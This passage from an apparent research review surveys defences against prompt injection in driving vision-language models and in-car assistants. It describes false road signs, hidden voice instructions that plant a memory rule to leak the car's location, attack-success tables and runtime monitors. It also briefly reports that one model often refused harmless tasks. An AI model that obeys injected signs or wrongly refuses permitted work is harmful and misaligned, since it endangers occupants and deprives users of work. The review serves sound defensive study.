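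Authentication, which means accepting instructions only from approved sources, has a similar problem. A smart speaker can learn the voices of a household, but a car can't know in advance everyone who may legitimately direct it on a public street or in a disaster area. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings and task.

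Chang and colleagues measured this trade-off with an image-editing agent based on GPT-4o. A filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading ones but also all the helpful ones. Their alternative uses three model calls. The first lists any text or symbols in the image, the second classifies them as helpful or misleading, and the third acts on that classification. Across seven models, the agents followed at most 3.3% of misleading instructions. Six of the models followed at least 90% of the helpful ones, while DeepSeek-VL followed only 38%.

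The judging step is essential. Using only the first step raised the share of misleading instructions that Gemini followed from 5.5% to 36.0%, probably because copying the words out turned them into ordinary text instructions. Computed pixel changes still succeeded against the full system in 34 to 56% of trials. If the judge classifies a sign as helpful, the agent follows the sign and ignores the user's request. An attacker whose sign passes the judge therefore gains more control than one whose sign only influences the model.

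The three-step system ignored the billboard and stopped for the "road closed" sign in the two edited street photographs that had misled the unprotected model. But the researchers acknowledge that three calls in a row may be too slow for driving. They also did not test the system against an attacker trying to deceive the judge.

### Keeping recognised signs and hiding everything else

A more obvious reply to the objection is to keep the signs that a conventional detector recognises and hide all other text. No one seems to have publicly tested this on a driving VLM, but its likely effects are fairly easy to predict.

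| Text in view | Hide all text | Keep only recognised signs |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speed limit | Hidden | Visible |
| Order written on a lorry | Hidden | Hidden |
| Billboard that reads "turn right" | Hidden | Hidden |
| Flagger's handwritten sign | Hidden | Hidden |
| Unusual message on an electronic sign | Hidden | Probably hidden |
| Attacker's copy of a standard detour sign | Hidden | Visible |

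This would be an improvement over hiding all text. It would block free-form sentences, including most of the signs in the experiments so far, while keeping the signs that drivers rely on most. An attacker would be limited to messages on the detector's list, as with a conventional system.

A filter that lets through only recognised signs would still hide unusual messages from flaggers and electronic signs, where a VLM is most useful. It would also let through a good copy of a real sign. The detector can make mistakes too, since researchers have already made production cars display the wrong sign by altering a sign's appearance. An attacker might be able to disguise an instruction as a recognised sign, although it would have to fool the detector while remaining readable to the VLM.

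The filter could also flag uncertain text instead of hiding it. For example, the car could slow down or ask a remote operator when it sees a handwritten sign in a work zone. An attacker could then cause a delay, but that is much less dangerous than sending the car onto a closed road.

### Ten injected clips in a million

In fleet analytics, the number of clips creates another problem. Suppose a fleet records one million clips and ten of them contain an injection. A detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean clips. The expected numbers are

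caught = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. The code-word detector that Li and Chen tested wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean images, which would mean about 139,000 false alarms here.

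Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were unrelated. Two detectors with these rates would catch about eight of the ten injections and raise about 100 false alarms. In practice there would probably be more false alarms, since an unusual but harmless sign could trigger both detectors.

A fleet operator could instead act on the alarms automatically, hiding the flagged text from the model and keeping the original video. A false alarm would then leave a few words out of a clip's description, and nobody would have to review it. This approach is riskier in a moving car, because the hidden text could be on a road sign the car needs to read. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one wrongly flagged frame every ten seconds on average.

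## Can a model be trained or told to ignore injected instructions?

Training can make a model ignore most readable instructions in images, as long as it never needs to follow any. In the best result so far, training cut the success rate of an adaptive attack on document images from 80–100% to zero and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Warnings in the prompt are easier to add but much less reliable. This is harder for a driving model than for a document reader because a driving model must follow genuine temporary signs, and no public experiment seems to have trained one to distinguish genuine signs from false ones.

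### Warnings in the system prompt

A developer can warn a model without training it, by adding a few sentences to the system prompt about how to treat text in images. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues tested two such warnings against images meant to make a model use a tool without permission. The first was that instructions in images do not come from the user. The second was to use tools only when the user asked, and it also described the attack's typical wording.

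| Warning | GPT-5.5 (% success) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Use tools only when the user asks | 46 | 8 | 18 |

The warnings helped two of the models a great deal and GPT-5.5 much less. The test favoured the defence, because the researchers had designed the images against unprotected models. They did not report how the warnings affected answers to ordinary questions.

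The attacker did adapt in a second test, on a simulated version of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people message through chat apps. OpenClaw's prompt already forbids the model to follow instructions in outside material. Text messages alone succeeded in 0% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an optimised image raised the success rates to 90% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A warning that works against text may therefore fail when the attacker can also send an image.

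Results from tests closer to real driving are no better. More than 40% of the attacks in Li and Chen's virtual scenes succeeded despite warnings to the model, and warnings against hidden sound had similarly uneven results.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

A model can also be trained to choose between conflicting instructions based on their source. The usual ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, puts the developer first, then the user, then material the model has fetched, such as web pages.

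*Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) extended this training to images. Each of its 7,192 examples pairs a developer's rule, such as a required number of paragraphs, with a user's request. Half of the requests conflict with the rule, and none of the examples concerns safety. The researchers turned requests into pictures of text and trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model tried several answers, and a simple program rewarded those that followed the developer when the two conflicted and the user otherwise.

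The researchers trained two small Qwen3-VL models and tested them on jailbreaks. In FigStep, a picture contains the whole forbidden request, while in the other test the attacker splits the request between a picture and typed text. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. All versions except the original had the same safety prompt.

| Version | 4B, FigStep (%) | 4B, split request (%) | 8B, FigStep (%) | 8B, split request (%) |
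|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 29.0 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| Safety prompt only | 13.8 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Trained on text | 9.8 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Trained on images | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Trained on both | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Training on text alone gave much of the benefit, and adding images helped the smaller model most. Including requests that conflicted with the rule mattered more than practice at reading images. When the researchers trained the smaller model only on image requests that complied with the rule, the split attack still worked 22.6% of the time.

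A third test, with mirrored text, went less well. Among the requests that the 8B model decoded, the attack succeeded 10.6% of the time with the safety prompt alone and 15.3% after mixed training. The trained model also decoded far more requests. Across all trials, the success rate rose from about 8% to about 15%, so the model's better reading of the text seems to have helped the attacker here too.

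Mixed training reduced the 8B model's ordinary performance slightly on images and more on text. Its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, fell from 72.9% to 72.6%, while its score on MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, fell from 82.6% to 79.1%. The trained model also answered fewer harmless requests in a text jailbreak test, 87.2% compared with 96.0% for the original. Adding the safety prompt lowered the trained model's MMMU score further, to 70.0%.

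The attacks came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to defeat the training. The attacker was also the user. Sansoterra and colleagues told their models to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input, which makes sense when the user uploads the picture. In a car, the same rule would give a pedestrian's sign the same priority as the passenger's request. A vehicle's model needs to give instructions in camera images lower priority than the passenger's, and Sansoterra and colleagues did not train their models to do that.

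Where the developer places the image in the conversation may also affect how well the attack works. In the *Repeat-After-Me* tests, the image was part of the user's message. The researchers did not test images that arrive as tool output, but they expect the attack to be weaker in that case because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority.

Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, did train models to treat text in images as mere data. Each of their hijacking examples shows a picture of a written task, such as translating a sentence, while the user asks the model only to copy out the text. The reward is

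v = 1 if NLD(y, t) < 0.1, otherwise 0

where y is the model's answer, t is the text in the picture and NLD is the share of characters that differ. A model that carries out the task instead of copying it earns nothing.

These examples were part of a set of 13,547, most of which taught ordinary skills such as keeping to a word limit. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score on the researchers' own test from 78.7% to 89.3%, while its average on nine general tests went from 66.8% to 67.2%. Training without the hijacking examples still raised the overall score to 88.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on them. Including the hijacking questions in the test lowered the model's score by 2.5 points before training and 1.9 points afterwards, so they were probably still harder for the trained model than the other questions. The test did not use attacks adapted to the training.

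This reward suits fleet software that has to describe a scene. It would train a driving model poorly, because the model would learn to copy out "road closed" but get no reward for stopping.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to resist the attacks that work. In February 2026, Peng and colleagues called this impractical for large VLMs because it takes a lot of computing power and harms ordinary performance. A result from October weakens that objection, at least for readable text.

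Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, started with 19,157 ordinary text tasks and hid a second instruction in the data for each one. During training, another language model rewrote the hidden instruction up to 240 times, keeping the versions that came closest to hijacking the model. The model then learned to prefer the answer it would have given without the injection. The training minimises

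L = −log σ( β log [ π(y₁ | x_inj) / π₀(y₁ | x_clean) ] − β log [ π(y₂ | x_inj) / π₀(y₂ | x_clean) ] )

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. The input is x_clean without the injection and x_inj with it, y₁ is the good answer and y₂ is the hijacked one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect.

The important choice is to use x_clean in the two denominators. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, used x_inj there, which tied the new model to the original's behaviour under attack. Because the original often obeyed the injection, this made training less effective. The new version compares the model with the original's behaviour on input without an injection.

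The researchers trained only on text but also tested the result on images. They ran the *Repeat-After-Me* attack on Qwen3.6-27B, with up to 1,600 attempts to find a working image for each task.

| Attacker's goal | Original (% success) | Meta-SecAlign (%) | SecPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal private data | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Use a tool | 96 | 77 | 0 |
| Misuse the OpenClaw agent | 80 | 92 | 0 |

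This is the strongest result for any method in this section because the attacker could keep adjusting the image. Accuracy on ordinary questions about document images fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. If each goal had 100 tasks, as in the original attack study, the true success rate could still be up to about 3% even with zero observed successes. The images contained readable text, so the result does not cover computed perturbations.

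Training required a manageable amount of computing. The 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips. The researchers then reused the attacks generated during that run to train the 27-billion-parameter model in 7 hours on 8 chips. They switched off step-by-step reasoning throughout, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a driving model that reasons before it acts.

Some text attacks still succeeded, at rates of up to 13.3% after 800 attempts. Those that worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. A false detour sign is similar, because it presents the detour as a way to reach the car's destination.

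Chen and colleagues also assume that the system specifies which inputs the model can trust. They leave out cases where the model should follow an instruction in the data because it fits the user's task, and they describe handling these cases reliably as an open problem. A car at a roadworks site would routinely face such cases.

### Hardening the vision encoder

Developers can instead change the vision encoder, commonly by training it to give an altered image nearly the same vectors as the original. Peng and colleagues list several methods that fine-tune encoders against attacks and say that these methods still need a lot of computing power. This training targets perturbations. It would not stop an instruction written on a legible sign, because the encoder is supposed to represent the sign's letters accurately.

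Weakening the components that read text, as *Dyslexify* does in CLIP, addresses attacks that use legible signs and needs no training signal. However, it would also weaken the information the model gets from real signs.

Another approach is to teach a model more about what real signs look like. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) had a VLM write descriptions of traffic signs, then trained conventional sign classifiers to match their image features to those descriptions. They used no attacked images in training, and the method adds no delay on the road. It raised accuracy by up to 12.5 percentage points when shadows disguised the signs and by up to 13.2 points under misleading natural light. Accuracy on normal signs stayed the same or improved in nearly all cases.

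These classifiers can only choose from a fixed list, so the study concerns misclassification, not injection. It could still help a filter that keeps recognised signs and hides other text, because such a filter depends on a classifier that attackers can't easily fool.

### Commercial models, and how far screen tests apply to roads

Commercial laboratories also train their models against injection, but they keep their large-scale methods private. According to Chen and colleagues in *SecPO*, recent company posts, including one from Anthropic about Claude Opus 5.0, report substantial progress. The researchers found that this model often refused harmless work. It completed 70.0% of 60 tasks that require an agent to change its plan because of what it reads, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. A driving model this cautious might stop at harmless signs.

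Image tests by outside researchers were less reassuring for slightly older models. With repeated attempts, the *Repeat-After-Me* attack made GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reveal private data in 99% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 90%. The tests used document images, however, and the attack's success depended heavily on how the text looked. The table shows how changing one feature at a time affected the tool attack.

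| Text in the image | GPT-5.5 (% success) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at the top | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| In the centre | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| On the left | 14 | 1 | 36 |
| On the right | 6 | 7 | 45 |
| Very small | 5 | 7 | 76 |
| Very low contrast | 0 | 0 | 77 |

A roadside attacker can't choose where the sign appears in the frame or how large it looks, so two of the three models might resist a sign better than they resist a hostile document. An attacker who designed the text for the centre or side of the picture might do better than these figures suggest.

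Attacks on the road are easier in two other ways. A tool attack has to make the model write an exact command with the right names and values, while an attack on a driving model may need to change only one word of its output. An injected order to turn also resembles the decision a driving model is already making. In the *SecPO* text tests, the trained model followed 12.3% of injections that resembled the user's task, compared with 7.6% of injections overall. Screen results therefore show whether a laboratory's training works in general, but they can't predict how often attacks using signs will succeed.

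### Treating a sign as evidence

The simplest rule to teach a model is that text it observes is never an instruction. A car that followed this rule literally would drive past a "road closed" sign and ignore a flagger's board. If the model instead obeyed anything that looks official, any attacker who could print a convincing sign could give the car instructions.

A better rule is to treat a sign as evidence about the road. The developer decides in advance that the car should, for example, find another route if the road is closed. The sign only helps establish whether it is closed. The *SecPO* model could already do something similar in an online shop, where it used untrusted data only to check a condition the user had set. The user asked it to replace some running shoes if their rating was below 4.0. It found a rating of 3.2 in the data and bought a better pair.

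How much evidence the car needs should depend on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that a sign is genuine, F the cost of following a false sign and G the cost of ignoring a genuine one. Following the sign is the better choice when

p > F / (F + G)

Suppose a sign says a road is closed, and we score the harm of a needless detour as 1 and of driving into a closed road as 50. The car should take the detour if it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the closure is real. Now suppose a sign tells the car to drive on while people are crossing. If a needless wait scores 1 and hitting someone scores 1,000, the car would need to be more than 99.9% sure of the sign before obeying it. The scores are invented, but they show why the same level of trust can't suit every sign.

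The rest of the scene changes p. Suppose a handwritten sign is equally likely to be genuine or false, and cones appear beside 80% of genuine signs and 5% of false ones. Seeing cones raises the probability that the sign is genuine to about 94%, and seeing none lowers it to about 17%. If attackers start putting cones beside false signs, cones soon become worthless as evidence. The most useful evidence is therefore the kind that is hard to fake from the roadside, such as other traffic turning off or a closure in the road authority's records.

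This approach has limits even when the model reasons well. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to turn to false information, such as an invented bug report that leads an agent to install something harmful. A false but convincing "road closed" sign works the same way, because it contains no instruction to ignore and even a careful driver might believe it.

Developers could teach a model to weigh signs this way by showing it the same sign in scenes that support it and scenes that contradict it, and rewarding the right action in each. Sansoterra and colleagues' results suggest that the contradictory scenes would be essential. The three-step judge that Chang and colleagues tested makes a similar judgement through prompts instead of training.

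### Does training on driving data help?

Burbano and colleagues tested only general-purpose models. They expected training on driving data to improve a model's driving but not to fix its weakness to attack, and left the question to future work. Later studies have tested driving-tuned models against other attacks, but there seems to be no public test of these models with readable signs.

The most encouraging evidence comes from perception tasks. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned VLMs to recognise traffic signs, keep to a lane and detect vehicles. Under attacks not seen in training, the models' accuracy fell by less than 8% on average, compared with 33 to 74% for conventional networks. Because the study compared two kinds of model, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the driving data.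 The attacks were also designed to cause errors rather than to inject instructions.

*RoboDriveVLM* comes closer to testing injection. Its researchers fine-tuned several driving systems on nuScenes, the road-scene dataset that Burbano and colleagues also used, and found them still highly vulnerable to corrupted prompts, some of which contained injected commands. These commands were in the typed prompt, not the camera image, but the result suggests that training a model to drive does not teach it whose instructions to ignore.

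Further training may make a model more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others. In *ReasonBreak*'s closed-loop runs, attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 48% on Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks meant to slow the model's reasoning worked better on the newer version. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may explain both changes. Like the tests in *RoboDriveVLM*, these attacks corrupted the model's text input.

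Camera attacks on driving models have mostly used patterns instead of words. Kong and colleagues designed a painted car that led several driving VLMs to give incorrect commands. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests patches on Dolphins and two other driving models in closed-loop simulation.

Training on ordinary driving data could even make a model more likely to obey signs, because almost every road sign in such data is genuine and the human driver usually obeys it. The footage also shows many billboards that drivers ignore, so a model could learn that advertising doesn't matter, but it would have few chances to learn that an apparent road sign can be fake.

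## How can the surrounding system limit the harm?

No filter or training method stops every injection, so a careful designer assumes that some will succeed and limits what a hijacked model can do. Ordinary software can enforce those limits and rule out some kinds of harm completely. These limits help much less when the attacker only needs the model to report something false.

### Mapping attacks on a cabin assistant

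AgentHeLLM is a method for finding ways to attack an in-car assistant while engineers are still designing it. Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich present it in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*. The method treats the harm someone could suffer separately from the ways an attacker could cause it. For the driver, it lists seven things to protect, including bodily health, privacy, money and reputation.

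To find possible attacks, the designer draws the system as a graph. Some nodes are actors, such as the driver, the assistant or an outside booking service. The others are data stores, such as messages, contacts and the assistant's memory. An actor can read from or write to a store, and can start a conversation with another actor or reply in an open one.

An attack combines a poison path, which delivers the hostile material, with any trigger paths needed to activate it. The method scores the difficulty of each step as

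Cost(step) = Cost(push) + Cost(activation) + Cost(consumption)

The push moves the material one step closer to the target. Activation opens a channel the attacker needs, for example by getting the assistant to contact a service that can then reply. Consumption gets the target to read what the attacker has left in a store. If the assistant checks that store automatically, the attacker doesn't need a separate trigger.

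A trigger can require an attack of its own. In one of the paper's examples, a manipulated WhatsApp message leads the driver to give the assistant a harmful request. The researchers also published a free tool that searches the graph for the easiest attacks. The tool can show that an attack path exists, but it can't estimate how likely the attack is to succeed because it treats every connection as equally easy to exploit. The researchers have not yet tested the method on production systems.

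### Tracing one attack

Suppose a stranger sends the driver a voice message with a hidden instruction. It tells the assistant to remember to send the car's location to an outside address whenever the weather is hot. The paper lists a similar memory rule among its examples, and the voice message is added here to make the attack multi-modal.

| Step | Path | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
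| 1 | Poison | The message reaches the driver's inbox | Blocking audio from unknown senders |
| 2 | Trigger | The driver asks to hear new messages | Very little, because the request is genuine |
| 3 | Poison | The model processes the hidden instruction | Audio filtering, or a model trained to resist it |
| 4 | Poison | The assistant saves the rule | Allowing only the driver's own requests to change memory |
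| 5 | Trigger | The weather turns hot and the assistant recalls the rule | Refusing to act on rules the driver has not approved |
| 6 | Harm | The assistant sends the location | A fixed list of recipients, or confirmation by the driver |

The list of recipients is probably the most dependable of these defences, because it works regardless of how the malicious instruction entered the system. The memory restriction is harder to build, since the system has to identify who made each request. Messages that agents exchange through the A2A protocol, for example, do not show whether an instruction came from a person or another agent.

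Breaking one link stops only this attack. The last three defences would not affect a hidden instruction to announce a false engine failure, for example, because it needs neither memory nor an outside recipient.

### Limits and vetoes on driving decisions

A driving system can restrict its VLM to a fixed set of manoeuvres. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks the paths proposed by an existing driving model and calls a VLM when it rejects them all. The VLM chooses from a library of manoeuvres, such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. Ordinary code then calculates the path within set limits, and a rule-based verifier checks it before the car moves.

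An attacker can still choose a harmful manoeuvre from the list, because any useful list has to include driving forward. The car therefore also needs a check that can veto the choice.

The most basic veto is a collision check. One version divides the distance to an obstacle by the car's approach speed and brakes if the result is under two seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 15 metres away would reach them in 1.5 seconds, so it would brake regardless of the text on a nearby sign. This kind of check could have overruled the model that identified a collision risk and still output a decision to proceed.

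The veto has to be independent of the model it checks. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) avoids VLMs in its safety layer because they may be slow and may hallucinate. A VLM in that role could also read the attacker's sign. *AutoAgent0* is only partly independent because it uses a VLM to help decide which detected objects are real. A sign that misled this VLM might remove a real obstacle from the verifier's input, though the paper did not test this.

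Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate AI-based system. But according to Waymo's earlier post, the component that receives the VLM's output also produces signals for validating the car's path, and it is unclear how much the layer relies on them. NVIDIA pairs the software that runs its Alpamayo model with a second, safety-certified system for perception and planning, which could provide a more independent check.

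*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes another type of monitor, which checks whether a driving model's path matches its stated reasoning. This monitor could catch a model that plans to stop and then drives on. But it would probably miss many injections, because a hijacked model may produce reasoning that supports the attacker's command, as GPT-4o did in the robotic car test by Burbano and colleagues.

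Collision checks also make mistakes, because they depend on accurate forecasts of how other road users will move (*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). A strict check can stop the car too often. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added the two-second rule to a driving model in simulation, and false alarms kept stopping the car until it ran out of time. The model's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, fell from 32.5 to 22.0.

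### A wrong turn that causes no collision

A collision check has no reason to reject a clear road that leads to the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this problem by giving a simulated car faulty high-level commands. The commands made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste so much of its travel budget that it could not finish. Their monitor accepts a command only if the car's predicted future stays within

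A = S_p ∩ S_m

where S_p is the set of physically safe states and S_m is the set of states from which the car can still complete its trip within the rules. They ran 108 simulations with each type of monitor.

| Monitor | Detected the fault (%) | Completed the trip (%) | Entered a restricted area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 0 | 40 | 41 |
| Physical safety with a backup controller | 0 | 44 | 31 |
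| Trip rules, current position only | 41 | 44 | 29 |
| Trip rules and physical safety, looking ahead | 59 | 73 | 15 |

The two conventional safety systems detected none of the faults. Checking the trip rules only at the car's current position didn't help the car finish more trips, because the monitor often intervened too late. The results strongly support checking a route as well as a path, but the faults were not injection attacks, and the monitor had the correct checkpoints and restricted areas in advance.

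Li and colleagues tried a simpler check that compares the model's path with the turn on the planned route. It found no conflicts in 96 simulated drives, so those drives do not show whether it would catch a hijacked turn. The check applies only where the planned route turns left or right, so it would miss a sign that made the car turn when the route went straight ahead.

A route check can't reject every departure from the plan, because the car sometimes has to follow a real diversion. But a check that accepts any diversion the VLM reports offers no protection against a false one.

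### Agreement with maps and other sensors

Maps can help settle some of these cases, because a sign that contradicts a mapped one-way street or speed limit is suspect. Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input alongside its sensors, and says this lets the car focus on what is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. An attacker would do best to imitate those signs, because real ones wouldn't be expected on the map either.

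Lidar and radar can confirm physical claims, such as the presence of barriers near a closure sign, but they cannot confirm that an unobstructed road is closed because of a gas leak. If the sensors cannot check a claim, the car should treat it as unconfirmed, because a lack of contradicting data is not evidence that the sign is genuine.

### Voting over several frames

A system could also ask the model about five camera frames and follow the majority. If each frame has an independent probability p of a hijack, the attacker wins the vote with probability

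P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At a hijack rate of 30% per frame, P is about 16%, so voting roughly halves the risk. Voting makes no difference at 50%, and above that it makes the attack more likely to succeed. At 80%, for example, P is about 94%.

Frames of the same sign are also not independent, because the same model reads the same words each time. Suppose 30% of signs hijack 90% of their frames, while the other 70% hijack about 4%. The average is still 30% per frame, but the attacker wins a five-frame vote about 30% of the time. Voting gives almost no benefit because the outcome depends mostly on which sign the attacker chose.

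In a simulated landing by Burbano and colleagues, one sign diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs, even though the height, viewing angle and lighting kept changing as the drone approached. This suggests that a real sign can keep misleading a VLM as the view changes. A vote among different kinds of evidence, such as a map, lidar and the VLM, should be less prone to shared errors than a vote among five answers from the same VLM.

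### A safe fallback

When a check rejects the model's plan, the car needs another way to continue or stop. A common design, called Simplex, switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. In the simulations by Tsai and Hariri, the backup controller kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. The backup should not take instructions from the VLM, because a sign that misled the VLM could then affect the backup as well.

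The supervisor that Li and colleagues designed takes control for at least about a second and can return it to the model once the model's plan looks acceptable. If the hostile sign is still in view, the model could follow it again as soon as it regains control. A car could instead wait to return control until it has passed the sign or a remote operator has looked at it.

A fallback can prevent a crash but leave the car short of its destination. In the *AutoAgent0* tests, some drives that would have ended in a collision ended in a stop instead, because the system could not find an acceptable way to continue. Stopping is usually better than crashing, but an attacker could trigger the fallback deliberately to block a road or strand a passenger. Stopping in a fast motorway lane can also be dangerous, so the right fallback depends on where the car is.

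### Keeping the cabin assistant away from the controls

The strongest protection for a cabin assistant is to give it no connection to steering or braking. For the functions it can operate, separate software should check every request against the state of the car. A request to unlock the doors may be fine when the car is parked, but the software should reject it at motorway speed, however convincing it sounds.

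*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could make such decisions itself. In each of its 202 scenarios, the model had to choose one of seven responses, such as carrying out a command, refusing it, asking for confirmation or telling the driver to use the physical controls. In 161 scenarios, carrying out the command immediately was the wrong choice.

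| Model | Chose the right response (%) | Wrongly carried out a command (of 161) | Recognised the need for manual control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4 | 22 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 2 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 3 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1 | 2 | 85 |

Even with nobody attacking them, the models made two or three errors. The researchers had also given them a correct transcript and accurate information about who was speaking and whether the voice might be a recording. Hidden sound could make any of that information wrong. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer must enforce the limits before any vehicle function runs.

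*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a layer of this kind, built for a simulated assistant. A language model first turns the manufacturer's written policy into rules that code can check. Under one rule, if the assistant switches on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is more than 20% open. Other checks reject values that a function doesn't accept and block certain actions until the user has agreed to them.

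The layer raised the share of tasks completed on a single attempt from 60.0% to 66.7%, but it also raised the average time per turn from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds. Much of the design relies on repeated calls to language models, so a manufacturer could avoid most of that delay by writing a few fixed safety rules in advance.

The test measured ordinary mistakes, and some of the checks would be weaker against an attacker. For example, the assistant can use a location code only if it appeared in earlier data. This prevents it from inventing a destination, but a code from a hostile service's reply might pass. The system can also generate several answers with the model and use the most common one. As with frames of one sign, this reduces random errors but not the effect of an injection that affects every answer.

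### Limited tools and useful confirmation

The system can limit harm by giving the assistant only the tools it needs for each task. While the assistant summarises a message, for instance, it could lose access to navigation, memory and outgoing messages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends making tool access narrow, temporary and easy to revoke. Restricting access is harder when the driver asks the assistant to navigate to an address in a message, because the task requires passing outside data to a tool.

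Asking an occupant to confirm an action can cover some of these cases. The survey advises describing what the action will do, since a question such as "continue?" gives the user little to judge. For example, a car could ask whether to send its current location to a named number. Ordinary software should write that question from the pending action, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly.

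A spoken "yes" is weak evidence of the driver's approval if the attacker can play sound in the cabin. A button press on the steering wheel would be harder to fake. The AgentHeLLM paper also warns that drivers have less attention to spare and may approve requests they would otherwise question. Frequent prompts make this worse, so it is better to block dangerous actions outright and save confirmation for unusual requests that could be legitimate.

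None of this stops the assistant from giving the driver a false warning. A manufacturer could allow only the diagnostic system to issue warnings about the car and give them a distinctive sound, but drivers would have to learn to distinguish them from what the assistant says.

### Fixed fields and human review in fleet analytics

Fleet software can process each clip in isolation, using a pattern described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). A separate model without tools reads each untrusted item and returns an answer in a restricted format, and another part of the system combines the answers. In the paper's example, the first model reports only whether a file contains an invoice, so a hostile file can at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice.

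A model that reads fleet clips could fill in similar fixed fields.

| Field | Permitted values | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Braking, near-collision, collision, none | Hide or invent an event |
| Phone in the driver's hand | Yes, no, unclear | Change the answer |
| Time of the event | A number within the clip | Direct a reviewer to the wrong moment |
| Words visible in the scene | Text that no agent receives | Mislead a person who reads it |

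With fixed fields, the instruction on the lorry to remove a driver from duty could not reach an agent as a request, because no field would carry it. However, fixed fields lose unusual details, which are often the reason for using a VLM. A fleet could keep a written description for people to read, as long as no agent with tools receives it.

Source labels help when text has to move between systems. They should record that a statement came from a clip, even after another model has summarised the statement.

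A person should watch the original video before the company disciplines a driver or decides a claim. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so it makes sense to reserve review for decisions with serious consequences. Seeing the clip before the AI's description might also help reviewers form an independent view.

Reviewing clips before disciplining a driver doesn't catch events that the software has dismissed. Random checks of dismissed clips can catch some of them. If managers watched a random 1% of these clips, any one event would have only a 1% chance of being seen, but a driver who hid 100 events would have about a 63% chance of having at least one watched.

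### How CaMeL separates control from data

Fixed fields work best for repetitive tasks, so an agent that handles many kinds of request needs a more flexible design. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, without reading it.

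An attacker can still misdirect an agent that separates a privileged model from a quarantined one. If a user asks the agent to send a document to an address in some meeting notes, text injected into the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document there without reading the injected text.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this problem. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source. A value derived from another keeps the earlier value's tag. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

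Suppose a fleet manager asks for a summary of yesterday's hard-braking event to go to the driver involved. CaMeL could handle it like this.

| Step in the plan | Source of the result | Could words in the clip change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the event | Motion data | No |
| Identify the driver | Shift records | No |
| Describe the clip, using the quarantined model | Video | Yes |
| Send the description to the driver | Shift records and video | The wording, but not the recipient |

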